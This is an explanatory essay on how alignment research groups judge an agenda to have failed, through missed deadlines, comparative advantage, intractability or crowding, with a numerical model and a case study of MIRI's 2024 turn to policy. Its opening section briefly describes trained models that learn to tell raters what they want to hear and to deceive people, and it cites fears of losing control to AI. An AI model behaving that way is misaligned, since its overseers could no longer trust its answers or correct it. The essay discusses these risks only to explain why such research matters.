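# Why an alignment research agenda is judged to have failed: too slow, wrong group, or unsolvable

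## Research agendas, deadlines and public verdicts of failure

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Groups in the field usually organise their work into research agendas, each a connected set of questions and methods meant to help make advanced AI safe. Sometimes a group publicly announces that one of its own agendas has failed or no longer deserves its effort. The reason may be that the work is too slow, that the group is the wrong one to do it, or that the problem has no solution as the group posed it. Other researchers and their funders then have to work out whether the verdict applies to them too.

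### What the research is for, and what an agenda looks like

Developers train a modern AI system's neural network rather than writing out the system's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs score well on some measure. A good score does not establish what the network is aiming at. If people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they like, an honest model will score well, but so will one that has learned to tell raters what they want to hear. The two models behave differently only where the raters cannot check the answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, expects that today's training methods would produce severe misalignment if developers scaled them up far enough, and is particularly concerned about powerful models that try to manipulate and deceive people.

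The field is broad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives one chapter to assessing risk, including the risk of losing control of a system, and another to developing trustworthy systems. It splits development into defining a system's purpose, building the system and verifying that it works as specified.

A research agenda is far narrower than any of these headings. ARC's, for example, starts with the question of whether anyone can beat random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Random sampling means running the network on many random inputs and counting what comes out, which will probably miss a dangerous output if it is rare enough. ARC hopes to do better by reasoning from the network's internal structure. Success would be a step towards formal explanations of why networks behave as they do, which ARC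 wants to use to build systems that stay aligned. The agenda can fail at any of these steps. Researchers may never answer the technical question, or they may answer it and find that the answer does not improve safety.

### Why the field has a deadline

In most sciences, a slow agenda is only a nuisance. A geologist who needs forty years to date a rock formation still gets the date. Alignment researchers, however, want their results before someone builds the systems that the results are about. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up on its main research of the previous three years, it wrote that the field "is working under a deadline" (MIRI, 2020).

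Alignment researchers disagree about how strict the deadline is. MIRI (2024) expects humanity to lose control of smarter-than-human systems and then go extinct, in which case a late result would be useless. ARC accepts that practitioners may adapt before misaligned systems do catastrophic damage, but argues that having good methods ready well in advance would lower the risk. On that view, a late result would be less valuable but still useful.

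The usual candidate for the deadline is the arrival of transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term for Open Philanthropy, a funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Roughly, it means AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

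- It can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the driving technology, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. An AI system that only sped up science might qualify as transformative. The bar is still much higher than the everyday word suggests. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

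### Where forecasts stand

A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to transformative AI arriving by different dates. People usually quote the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Most forecasters predict AGI or a similar milestone, and their definitions differ enough that a gap of two or three years between medians may not reflect any real disagreement.

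Some of the shortest timelines in late 2026 come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. This surprised the forecasters, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their own model had given under a 4% chance to an acceleration of the size METR's figures imply.

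Broader panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May in which the median expert put an 80% chance on AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, is 2047. The experts also gave an average chance of 35% that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, which is about as close as a survey comes to asking about transformative AI directly.

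People who work on AI safety fall in between. The 59 respondents to the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gave a median forecast of 2033 for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Selection makes that figure earlier, since people who think AGI is far off have less reason to work in AI safety.

Broad surveys give only a loose measure of how far these views have moved since 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers and found a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than in the group's 2022 survey. The 2026 panel's question was worded differently, so the closeness of its date, 2050, to 2047 may be a coincidence. Individual forecasters' records show the change more clearly. The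 table gives the median AGI forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two members of the AI Futures Project. The first three rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the two reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
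|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The November forecast puts the group's even-odds date near the start of 2028. Lifland's date is therefore about a decade earlier than it was in January 2024, while Kokotajlo's moved more than three years later and then most of the way back. Wiblin (2026) described a similar shift in the wider AI world, where short timelines became widespread in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and sentiment moved towards longer timelines in the second half of that year.

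There is some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI had found, in September 2026, after the spring panel had given its answers. Still, underestimates of progress on benchmarks and mathematics do not show how much the same people are underestimating the automation of whole occupations. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment and GDP so far, and none have appeared.

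The spread of dates matters more to an alignment agenda than any single date. Work that needs ten years fits comfortably before 2050 but not before 2033, let alone 2028. A group that judged its work too slow in November 2026 could have had a deadline several years earlier than the one it had in January, even though the work itself had not changed.

### The groups

MIRI is the oldest organisation whose verdicts are relevant to this subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think the theory was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It has gone through several research agendas since, and it now puts policy and public communication ahead of research.

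ARC works mostly on theory and, unusually, has published a condition for stopping. It expects to keep working on problems of this kind until it grows enough to branch out or becomes more pessimistic about whether they are tractable.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team tries to explain neural networks' behaviour from their internal computations. One of its tools was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents a network's internal activity as a few active features at a time, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a concept a person can recognise. In 2025 the team announced that it was giving SAEs a lower priority.

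The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, pays outside teams through its £59m *Safeguarded AI* programme to develop mathematical tools for proving that software and control systems behave correctly. ARIA changed the programme's course after frontier AI advanced faster than it had projected. A funder's verdict can end other people's projects. ARIA cancelled a planned funding call for uses of AI in physical systems, though it let projects already under way run to completion.

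### Reasons to stop

A timeline verdict is the judgement that a research agenda might succeed eventually but will not do so before the deadline. Suppose a crew is building a bridge in a valley that is due to flood. The design is sound and the crew is competent, but at the present pace they will finish a month after the water arrives, so they stop and fill sandbags instead. They would go back to the bridge if the flood were later or if someone brought a faster crane.

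A group can also stop because of comparative advantage, when it gives up more by pursuing the agenda than another group would. Suppose a crew is building a bridge, but its members are the only people in the valley who can dig wells, and a crew of bridge-builders sits idle in the next village. It makes sense for the first crew to dig even if it is better at building bridges. The same reasoning can also justify carrying on. When MIRI moved towards policy, staff member Lisa Thiergart dissented on record, arguing that MIRI's comparative advantage over the medium to long term lay in research.

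An intractability verdict is the judgement that a problem, as posed or by a particular method, cannot be solved however long people work on it. Suppose a crew is building a timber bridge to an island shown on a map. If the island does not exist, neither another decade nor a bigger crew would help. If it exists but the gap is too wide for timber, a steel bridge may still reach it. In practice, it therefore matters a good deal whether the verdict is about the problem or only the method.

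A fourth verdict, the marginal one, holds that an agenda has value but already has more people than it deserves. People often mistake it for one of the other three. If two hundred volunteers turn up to build a bridge that has room for fifty, the foreman may tell the next arrival to help somewhere else, even though he thinks the bridge is worth building, expects to finish it and has no complaint about the newcomer's skills. People can easily hear this verdict as "this work is useless", especially when they are the ones turned away.

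The survey of AI safety leaders shows how the confusion can arise. The organisers asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and let respondents pick up to three of 14. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth. The question was about where to add resources, so a respondent could think technical research indispensable and still send the next million pounds to policy work. A quick reader could mistake the result for a profession losing faith in its own subject. A companion question used the phrase "on the current margin", but one commenter suspected that respondents had interpreted even that differently, with some imagining the whole field growing and others imagining a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another.

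### What outsiders can learn from a verdict

A doctoral student may spend a year on an agenda and then learn that the group that started it has stopped. The student then knows that some well-informed people no longer think the work is the best use of their own time. Whether it is still a good use of the student's time depends on why the group stopped, and on whether that reason would hold for someone with different skills and timelines.

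Outsiders may also find it hard to see the evidence behind the decision. MIRI kept most of the research it abandoned in 2020 private, so outsiders could read its verdict and a short explanation but could not check the work. When several groups are pessimistic, their views are not always independent evidence. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever formed original lines of attack on the alignment problem, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. If that is right, their failures may reflect those assumptions more than the problem itself. The commenter compared them to late-nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest. Anyone trying to learn from a group's decision to stop therefore has to ask what the group found out about the problem and how much its own circumstances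 influenced the decision.

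## A numerical model of the reasons for stopping

A group that stops work on an agenda has compared it with the other work it could do. Writing that comparison as arithmetic makes it easier to see which parts concern the problem and which concern the group. The model below uses hypothetical numbers. For real agendas, the best available numbers are rough personal estimates, such as the probabilities that people at ARC have put on theirs.

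### The inputs

The probability that group g's agenda succeeds by deadline D is q × F(g, D). Here q is the probability that the problem, as the group has posed it, has a solution that the group's method can reach, and F(g, D) is the probability that the group finds that solution by D, if it exists.

Splitting the chance this way has a precedent in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), which estimates a research problem's tractability from the likelihood of eventual success, a term for how long success may take, and a correction for whether success is plausible yet at all. In the paper's examples, a perpetual motion machine scores badly because it is probably impossible (a low q in the notation used here), and sending people to other stars scores badly because nobody will manage it soon (a low F).

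The other three inputs are values. V is the value of succeeding in time. B is the value of partial results, meaning whatever the work produces whether or not anyone solves the main problem: software, negative results, trained researchers. C is the value of the best alternative use of the same people and money. The group should continue when

q × F(g, D) × V + B > C

V, B and C can be in any unit, as long as all three use the same one. With V at 100, each percentage point in the chance of success is worth one point. If B is then 0 and C is 5, the group needs a better than 5% chance of success to justify carrying on.

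### Where each verdict fits

Judging an agenda intractable means judging that q is near zero. Extra time and better researchers can raise only F, so the product of q and F stays negligible.

A timeline verdict means that F(g, D) is near zero for every group at the expected deadline, though q may be fairly high. The condition covers every group because, if another team could finish in time, the first team would have learned that it is too slow itself but little about whether the deadline is too early for the agenda.

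A comparative-advantage verdict means that the inequality fails for this group but holds for another. Suppose q is 0.5. A strong group has an F of 0.6, so its work is worth 30 points, but its members could do something else worth 40. A weaker group has an F of 0.3, so its work is worth 15, and its best alternative is worth 5. The strong group should stop and the weaker one should continue, even though the strong group is twice as likely to succeed. Economists use the same reasoning to explain trade between countries.

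The marginal verdict needs a separate calculation, because one more researcher changes the left-hand side only slightly. What counts is the size of that change compared with the newcomer's own alternative. In an earlier essay Cotton-Barratt worked out a rough formula for problems so poorly understood that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort they need. Suppose the effort required is at most y, that z units of effort have already failed, and that each doubling of effort is as likely to bring success as the one before. The chance that the next unit solves the problem is then

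1 / (z × ln(y/z))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Put y at 1,000 researcher-years. After 10 fruitless researcher-years, the next one has a 2.2% chance of success. After 100, it has a 0.4% chance. The formula takes for granted that a solution exists (for a doubtful problem, multiply by q), so the fivefold drop comes entirely from how many people got there first.

Crowding also depends on the deadline. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) pointed out that if a solution is needed early, fewer people will have had time to work on it, so an extra unit of work is worth more than if the solution is needed late. This is a reason to lean towards work aimed at early deadlines, but only if that work has some prospect of producing results in time.

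### Two agendas that look the same at five years

Agenda A is promising but slow. Its q is 0.5, and its F is 0.04 if the deadline is five years away and 0.5 if it is twenty years away. Agenda B is fast but unlikely to work. Its q is 0.02, and its F is 1 for both deadlines, because if its method works, the group will certainly know within five years.

With a five-year deadline, Agenda A's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.04 and Agenda B's is 0.02 × 1, both 2%. If C is 5 points and there are no partial results, both groups should stop. Extending the deadline to twenty years raises Agenda A's chance to 25%, because its group had a timeline problem, but leaves Agenda B's at 2%, because its group had an intractable problem.

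Nobody knows the deadline, so a reader has to average over the possibilities. The table shows the averages for readers who assign different probabilities to the five-year deadline and the remaining probability to the twenty-year one. A score above 5 means "continue".

| Probability of a five-year deadline | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 11.2 | 2.0 |
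| 20% | 20.4 | 2.0 |
| 0% | 25.0 | 2.0 |

Suppose the group behind Agenda A announces that it is stopping because it is 90% sure of the five-year deadline. Given that estimate, the group is right to stop, since 4.3 is less than 5, and a reader who shares its timelines should stop too. A reader who gives the five-year deadline only a 20% chance gets 20.4 for the same agenda and should carry on, even if they agree with everything the group wrote about the research. If Agenda B's group made the announcement, both readers should stop.

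The reader in the 60% row is the most likely to go wrong. Their median deadline is five years, and if they put only that into the model, they get a 2% chance and give up. The average over both deadlines is 11.2%, more than twice the chance needed to justify continuing. In this example, a reader has to be at least 87% confident of the early deadline before stopping makes sense, so judging an agenda by a single expected date is safe only for people who are nearly sure of that date.

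The table also uses a constant V, though V may vary with the deadline. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a research note from the organisation Forethought, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Its two estimators judged that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future would be 55 to 90% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2045 case, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence later. They describe several of the underlying numbers as illegible guesses. Halving V at the twenty-year deadline would lower the threshold for stopping from 87% to about 71%, so continuing would still be the better choice in the 60% row.

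### What to replace and what to learn from

A reader can replace the group's inputs for the deadline, skills and the alternative, C, without disputing anything the group discovered. Skills matter because F depends on who is doing the work. C also varies between people, because a theorist who leaves an agenda may have a policy job waiting and a student may not. For reasons of this kind, the Forethought note suggests that researchers who already know the field well and can start immediately should concentrate on short timelines, while funders should look to scenarios closer to 2035, because large sums take time to spend well.

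By contrast, q is the same for everyone. Whether a method can reach a solution does not depend on who is evaluating it, so if a group finds evidence that the method cannot, everyone should consider that evidence. Suppose Agenda A's group had instead said that it had lowered q from 0.5 to 0.1, and gave persuasive reasons. The reader with long timelines, who scored the agenda at 20.4, would then get 4.1 and should stop. The two announcements might look much alike, since in both cases a respected group has dropped the same agenda.

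Two of the replaceable inputs, the deadline and F, depend on facts that are the same for every group. There is only one true deadline, so a group's opinion about it is some evidence. But an alignment group usually has no special knowledge of when transformative AI will arrive, and the reader can consult the same public forecasts. A team inside an AI company that has seen unreleased models is an exception. F depends partly on how much work is left. If a group reports that a step took three years instead of the expected six months, some of the delay may be its own fault, but everyone else should probably raise their estimate of the work required.

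### "Never" and "not yet"

The model clearly distinguishes q from F, but in practice a group would find it hard to tell which is low. It mostly observes that it has not succeeded, and it would observe that if either number were low.

How much a failure should lower q depends on how likely success was by that point. By Bayes' rule, the new value is

q × (1 − F) / (1 − q × F)

Five years of failure reduce q to zero for Agenda B, but only from 0.5 to 0.49 for Agenda A, because hardly anyone expected a result from A so soon. If Agenda A's group had been overconfident at the start and thought its F at five years was 0.9, the same failure would have reduced its q from 0.5 to 0.09. The group would have announced that the problem was intractable, when its mistake was expecting a result too soon.

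Economists often model research as work on a single project that is either good or bad, without the searcher knowing which. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) describes how, in these standard models, each failure makes the searcher more pessimistic, until the searcher quits at some finite time. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) adds the possibility that the project is good but the problem is hard. The solver can spend resources to think up new approaches, without knowing whether each one is valid or whether the problem is easy. A valid approach produces a breakthrough quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard.

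This changes what a second failure means. In one of Wu's numerical examples, an approach starts with a 50% chance of being valid, and one unit of fruitless effort cuts that to 20.1%. The solver then spends one unit on a different approach, which also fails. The chance that the first approach was valid rises to 20.8%, because the problem now looks harder, and failure on a hard problem is weaker evidence against an approach. The expected rate of breakthroughs on the first approach still falls. In the terms used here, q has risen slightly and F has dropped by more. Prospects for an untried approach have also worsened, so Wu's ideal solver sometimes returns to methods it had abandoned, which it would never do if it knew the difficulty from the start.

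The same algebra applies to a medical trial of a treatment that may cure people. The share of patients who have relapsed by time t is p × F₀(t), where p is the share who will ever relapse and F₀(t) is the share of those who have relapsed by t. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that if follow-up ends too early, patients who will never relapse look exactly like patients who have not relapsed yet, and no one can estimate p from the data. Its example is a leukaemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. Over the full period the curve flattens, with no relapses, deaths or other treatment failures for more than a year at the end, which suggests that some patients are cured. When the same data are cut off after one year, the flat stretch disappears. An alignment group is in a worse position, because it observes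 one agenda instead of many patients and may have to stop observing at the deadline.

In mathematics, "not yet" has recently proved to be the right answer for many open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how AI, or people using it, solved dozens of them within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had put to one model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, with an average of roughly three hours of ordinary computing per result. The solved problems had been solvable all along, so the new solver raised F without changing q. This sample is biased, though, because it can't include problems that have no solution, and the 3,600 or so problems without a result could be solvable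 or unsolvable.

Surveys can fail to separate the two numbers even when they ask about tractability directly. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety research from 1 to 5. They defined an area as tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer, averaged 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability among the eight people who rated it. O'Brien and colleagues infer that areas with this profile probably need larger programmes lasting several years, which would mean that F is low at two years and $10 million. The raters may have meant that, but they could equally have given the same score because they doubted that the problem has a solution.

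### The wording of the problem

Even a well-founded q applies only to one statement of a problem. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 78 were counterexamples. For each of these, q was zero for anyone trying to prove the false statement but one for anyone trying to find out whether it was true.

A result from theoretical computer science shows how much can depend on the wording. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n², and in decades of trying, researchers had improved on it only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Many assumed that nothing substantially faster existed. Researchers had proved this for restricted kinds of algorithm, such as those that learn about the list only by testing combinations of three numbers at a time, so q is zero for algorithms of that kind. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and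 Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a different kind of algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude, whose running time grows as n to the power 1.9992.

The two researchers had come close to the idea themselves. They had tried similar approaches based on other algebraic identities, without success. The version that worked relies on an identity that Schönhage published in 1981. If they had announced that adapting fast matrix multiplication was a dead end, they would have drawn too broad a conclusion from honest failures.

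The opposite mistake is also possible. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the running time, before allowing for any extra overhead. This answers the theoretical question of whether the n² barrier can be broken, but it doesn't give programmers a usefully faster program. So when an alignment group gives a q, readers need to know exactly what would have counted as a solution, and whether a weaker result would have been enough to make AI systems safer.

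### When partial results decide the matter

If Agenda B's partial results are worth 6 points, the rest of the calculation doesn't matter. The agenda should continue under any deadline, even if q is zero, because 6 points already exceeds the 5 available elsewhere.

The 3SUM case includes a B of this sort. For years, complexity theorists had been building reductions, which are procedures for turning a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. They used them mainly to argue that if 3SUM or a few similar problems were hard, many others must be hard too. The hardness assumption turned out to be false, but the reductions were still valid, and they turned the new algorithm into faster methods for many other problems, including ways of comparing tree-shaped data such as the folded structures of RNA. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call this a great success for their field.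 Vassilevska Williams helped build the reductions and so is not a neutral judge, but the speed-ups have been proven mathematically.

B can also be negative. One respondent to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues worried that research on forecasting new AI capabilities might help developers build them, which could cancel out the safety benefit. A group with that worry might drop an agenda even if it expected to finish on time.

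B is probably the easiest input to inflate. A group that likes its agenda can nearly always point to something useful that came out of it, and outsiders will struggle to judge its value. A group can also stop because B has shrunk, for example because another team has released a better version of its software, even though its estimates of q and F haven't changed. If it announces only that the agenda "is no longer promising", readers may lower their estimate of q for no reason.

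## The verdict that an agenda cannot succeed in time

A group that gives up an agenda for lack of time is relying on four premises:

- The deadline is near.
- At the present pace, the work will take longer than that.
- Nobody can raise the pace by enough to make up the difference.
- Unfinished work will be worth little when the deadline arrives.

If any of the four premises is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, although the group may have another good reason to stop. A reader who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 41% sure that all four are true. The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Forecasters can help with the deadline, but only people who know the research can judge how much of it remains, and the value of a partial solution depends largely on who would be around to use it.

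### What MIRI decided in 2024

In January 2024 MIRI, under its new chief executive Malo Bourgon, announced that it thought the alignment field was "very unlikely" to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Its 2020 announcement had been about its own research push, but a verdict about timelines has to cover the whole field.

MIRI then prioritized policy and communications, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Research would probably get a lower priority.

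GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. The public and policymakers had also taken arguments about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week, and Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that opened with a request for each guest's probability of doom. MIRI still thought its policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

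In the numerical model's notation, F had fallen and C, the value of the best alternative, had risen. MIRI did not separate the two effects, so a reader can't tell whether the fall in F would have been enough by itself.

MIRI also kept some alignment research. Its Agent Foundations team, which works on the mathematics of reasoning and goal-directed behaviour, had stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though MIRI had not tried to expand it. MIRI's 2024 plan was to continue its existing programmes, explore new ideas and add research to support its policy work. Staff differed in how much hope they had for the technical research. Soares and Yudkowsky had the least, because both thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of cognitive ability.

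### How near the deadline is

In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. The median answer was 9 years (2032) and the mean was 14.6 years (2038). One person answered 52 years, which accounts for much of the gap between the median and the mean. MIRI did not give the number of respondents, but if there were ten, the other nine averaged 10.4 years.

These forecasts are short, but they do little by themselves to show that an agenda cannot succeed in time. A researcher whose median is nine years thinks a later date is as likely as an earlier one, and an agenda that needs twelve years would finish in time in many of those later cases. To conclude from this poll that success was "very unlikely", MIRI also had to believe that the work would take much longer than a decade.

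MIRI's later statements are hard to compare with the poll. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives a wide range: MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. In October 2026 Soares, now MIRI's president, said on a podcast that there was a chance of more than 50% "that we don't have a decade" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). The question was about human survival rather than AGI, but AI has to exist before it can kill everyone, so the answer implies that Soares thinks dangerously capable AI will more likely than not arrive before late 2036. That is compatible with the 2023 median of 2032 and with a much earlier date.

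Some people outside MIRI now expect a far closer deadline than its staff did in 2023. Paul Christiano, who heads ARC, said in an interview (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*) that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year. This premise looks stronger at the end of 2026 than when MIRI relied on it, though the broad expert panels still disagree.

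### How much work is left

MIRI argued that the work would take too long because humanity's understanding of how to align smarter-than-human systems is "vastly lower" than the task probably requires. It included its own research in that assessment. It thought most of the field was either working on something else or assuming away the hard parts.

This verdict is an expert judgement about how much work remains, made without a measured rate of progress. A stronger case would list the remaining steps and compare them with how long similar steps have taken, but people don't agree on the list, or even on what counts as a step. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Somebody who counts good behaviour in today's models as progress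 will think the field is moving fast, but may see hardly any movement if they count only methods that would still work on systems smarter than their overseers.

One reply to MIRI's update disputed that slow progress so far predicts slow progress later. The commenter, who also counted only ten to twenty people with original lines of attack, argued that conceptual progress often comes suddenly, as it seemed to with Einstein, Newton and Darwin. Before a breakthrough, outsiders mostly see that "that person is doing some weird thing over there". The commenter thought someone might solve technical alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner.

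The examples support the objection less than they seem to. Darwin had been working on natural selection for about twenty years before publishing *On the Origin of Species*, so the theory seemed sudden mostly to its readers. The examples are also all successes, and far more people have done something strange for decades and found nothing. But the objection does somewhat weaken MIRI's premise. If outsiders can't see a breakthrough coming, a lack of visible progress is only weak evidence that none is close. And if very few people have tried anything original, the field's record is little guide to what a larger and more varied group would achieve.

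Another commenter remembered arguing with MIRI in 2011, when it had seemed overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment. They suspected that it was now overconfident about the difficulty. But they put the chance of doom from alignment failure at about 50% and thought that was more than enough to justify a pause. On that view, there is a case for MIRI's new policy work even if its verdict on timing is wrong. A commenter defending MIRI's strategy, however, admitted they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that "we won't crack open alignment in time".

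### Why more people may not help

A field that is behind schedule would normally hire more people, but whether this works depends on the kind of research. In 2022, Soares, who was then running MIRI, distinguished research that many people can do at once from research that has to happen in sequence, usually inside one head, because each idea depends on the one before. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a forum post that asks whether there is any way around this limit, repeats two of Soares's examples of sequential research, Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry.

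Soares illustrated the point with invented numbers. In his example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four parts, each of which takes 25 years however many people are available. If four people work on those parts and 18 work on the rest, the whole job takes 50 years. With 36 on the rest, it takes 25. With 180, the divisible work takes only five years, but the job still takes 25 because each of the four long parts takes that long.

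Soares used these numbers to criticise research that helps alignment but also brings AGI closer. If AGI is 26 years away, the alignment work can be finished a year early. A project that completed all 900 divisible person-years but brought AGI forward by two years would still prevent alignment from being finished in time, because only 24 years would remain for indivisible work that takes 25.

Another reason Soares doubted that hiring would help is that skilled newcomers to alignment, at least those with a vision of their own, tend to start in a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one. Quadrupling their number doesn't finish any single agenda in a quarter of the time. Adding people to the same agenda also has a limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that if two research teams do the same work, the second team's work is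 mostly worthless, because an idea only needs to be discovered once.

But each new direction is also another chance to succeed. Suppose the deadline is nine years away and there are fifty independent directions, each with a 2% chance of working. If each takes five years, there is a 64% chance that at least one works in time. If each takes 25 years, there is no chance. So the argument depends on how long the shortest promising route is, and a large, varied field is more likely to contain a short one. For roughly this reason, Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, drew the opposite lesson to MIRI's, arguing that because the existing teams might not have enough sequential time, the field should run more agendas in parallel and choose ones that would fail for different reasons.

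Neither Soares nor Kidd has shown how much of alignment is sequential. General relativity is an example of sequential work, and it took Einstein about eight years, which would just fit inside the median forecast of MIRI's staff. Any estimate also has to include the time needed to train researchers. One commenter suggested that MIRI try a long, intensive training programme before giving up, and compared it with a bachelor's degree followed by a master's. That would take five or six years, so with a nine-year deadline the graduates would have three or four years left for research. AI systems could speed up the work in a way that hiring can't, which is probably the most serious threat to the premise for anyone making the argument now.

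### What unfinished work is worth

MIRI expects extinction, so it sees little difference between a theory that is nearly finished at the deadline and one that was abandoned. Supporting this premise would require evidence that nobody, including the AI companies' own safety staff, could use the partial results in time.

MIRI's past agendas suggest that research that doesn't succeed in making AI safe can still be useful, though some of it is more useful than the rest. In the comments on MIRI (2025), its fundraising appeal, an employee gave a personal opinion that the Agent Foundations work was a success, because many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The same employee thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". An employee isn't a neutral judge, and ideas can shape a discussion without making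 any AI system safer.

The deadline also affects what sort of work is worth starting. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, favours leaving research on the details of a specific risk until later, because people understand a danger better as it approaches. Three other kinds of work do more good early. Setting a field's direction is easier before many people have committed to one. Gaining skills or recruiting colleagues early benefits all the years of work that follow. Research with great "serial depth", a long chain of steps that have to happen in order, needs an early start to be finished in time. Ord concluded that the field should put more effort into direction, skills and growth over the next decade, and more into specific risks in the decades after that.

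That first decade ended in 2024. Ord's schedule more or less works for a reader who expects AGI in 2050, but one who expects it in 2028 has no later decades to plan for. A student recruited now would contribute little before then, and there is no reason to wait until the danger is clearer. Work that must be done in a long sequence is affected most, because it should have started years ago.

### The case for a long-term bet

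*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* draws the opposite conclusion from the same premises. It argues that a researcher who is convinced that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon, and that no approach can reduce the chance of this in the near term, should work on something slow. Slow work will probably never be finished, but it might be if the catastrophe comes later than expected, whereas by assumption quick work can't help at all. On this argument, recruiting researchers and doing foundational work are worthwhile even for a pessimist.

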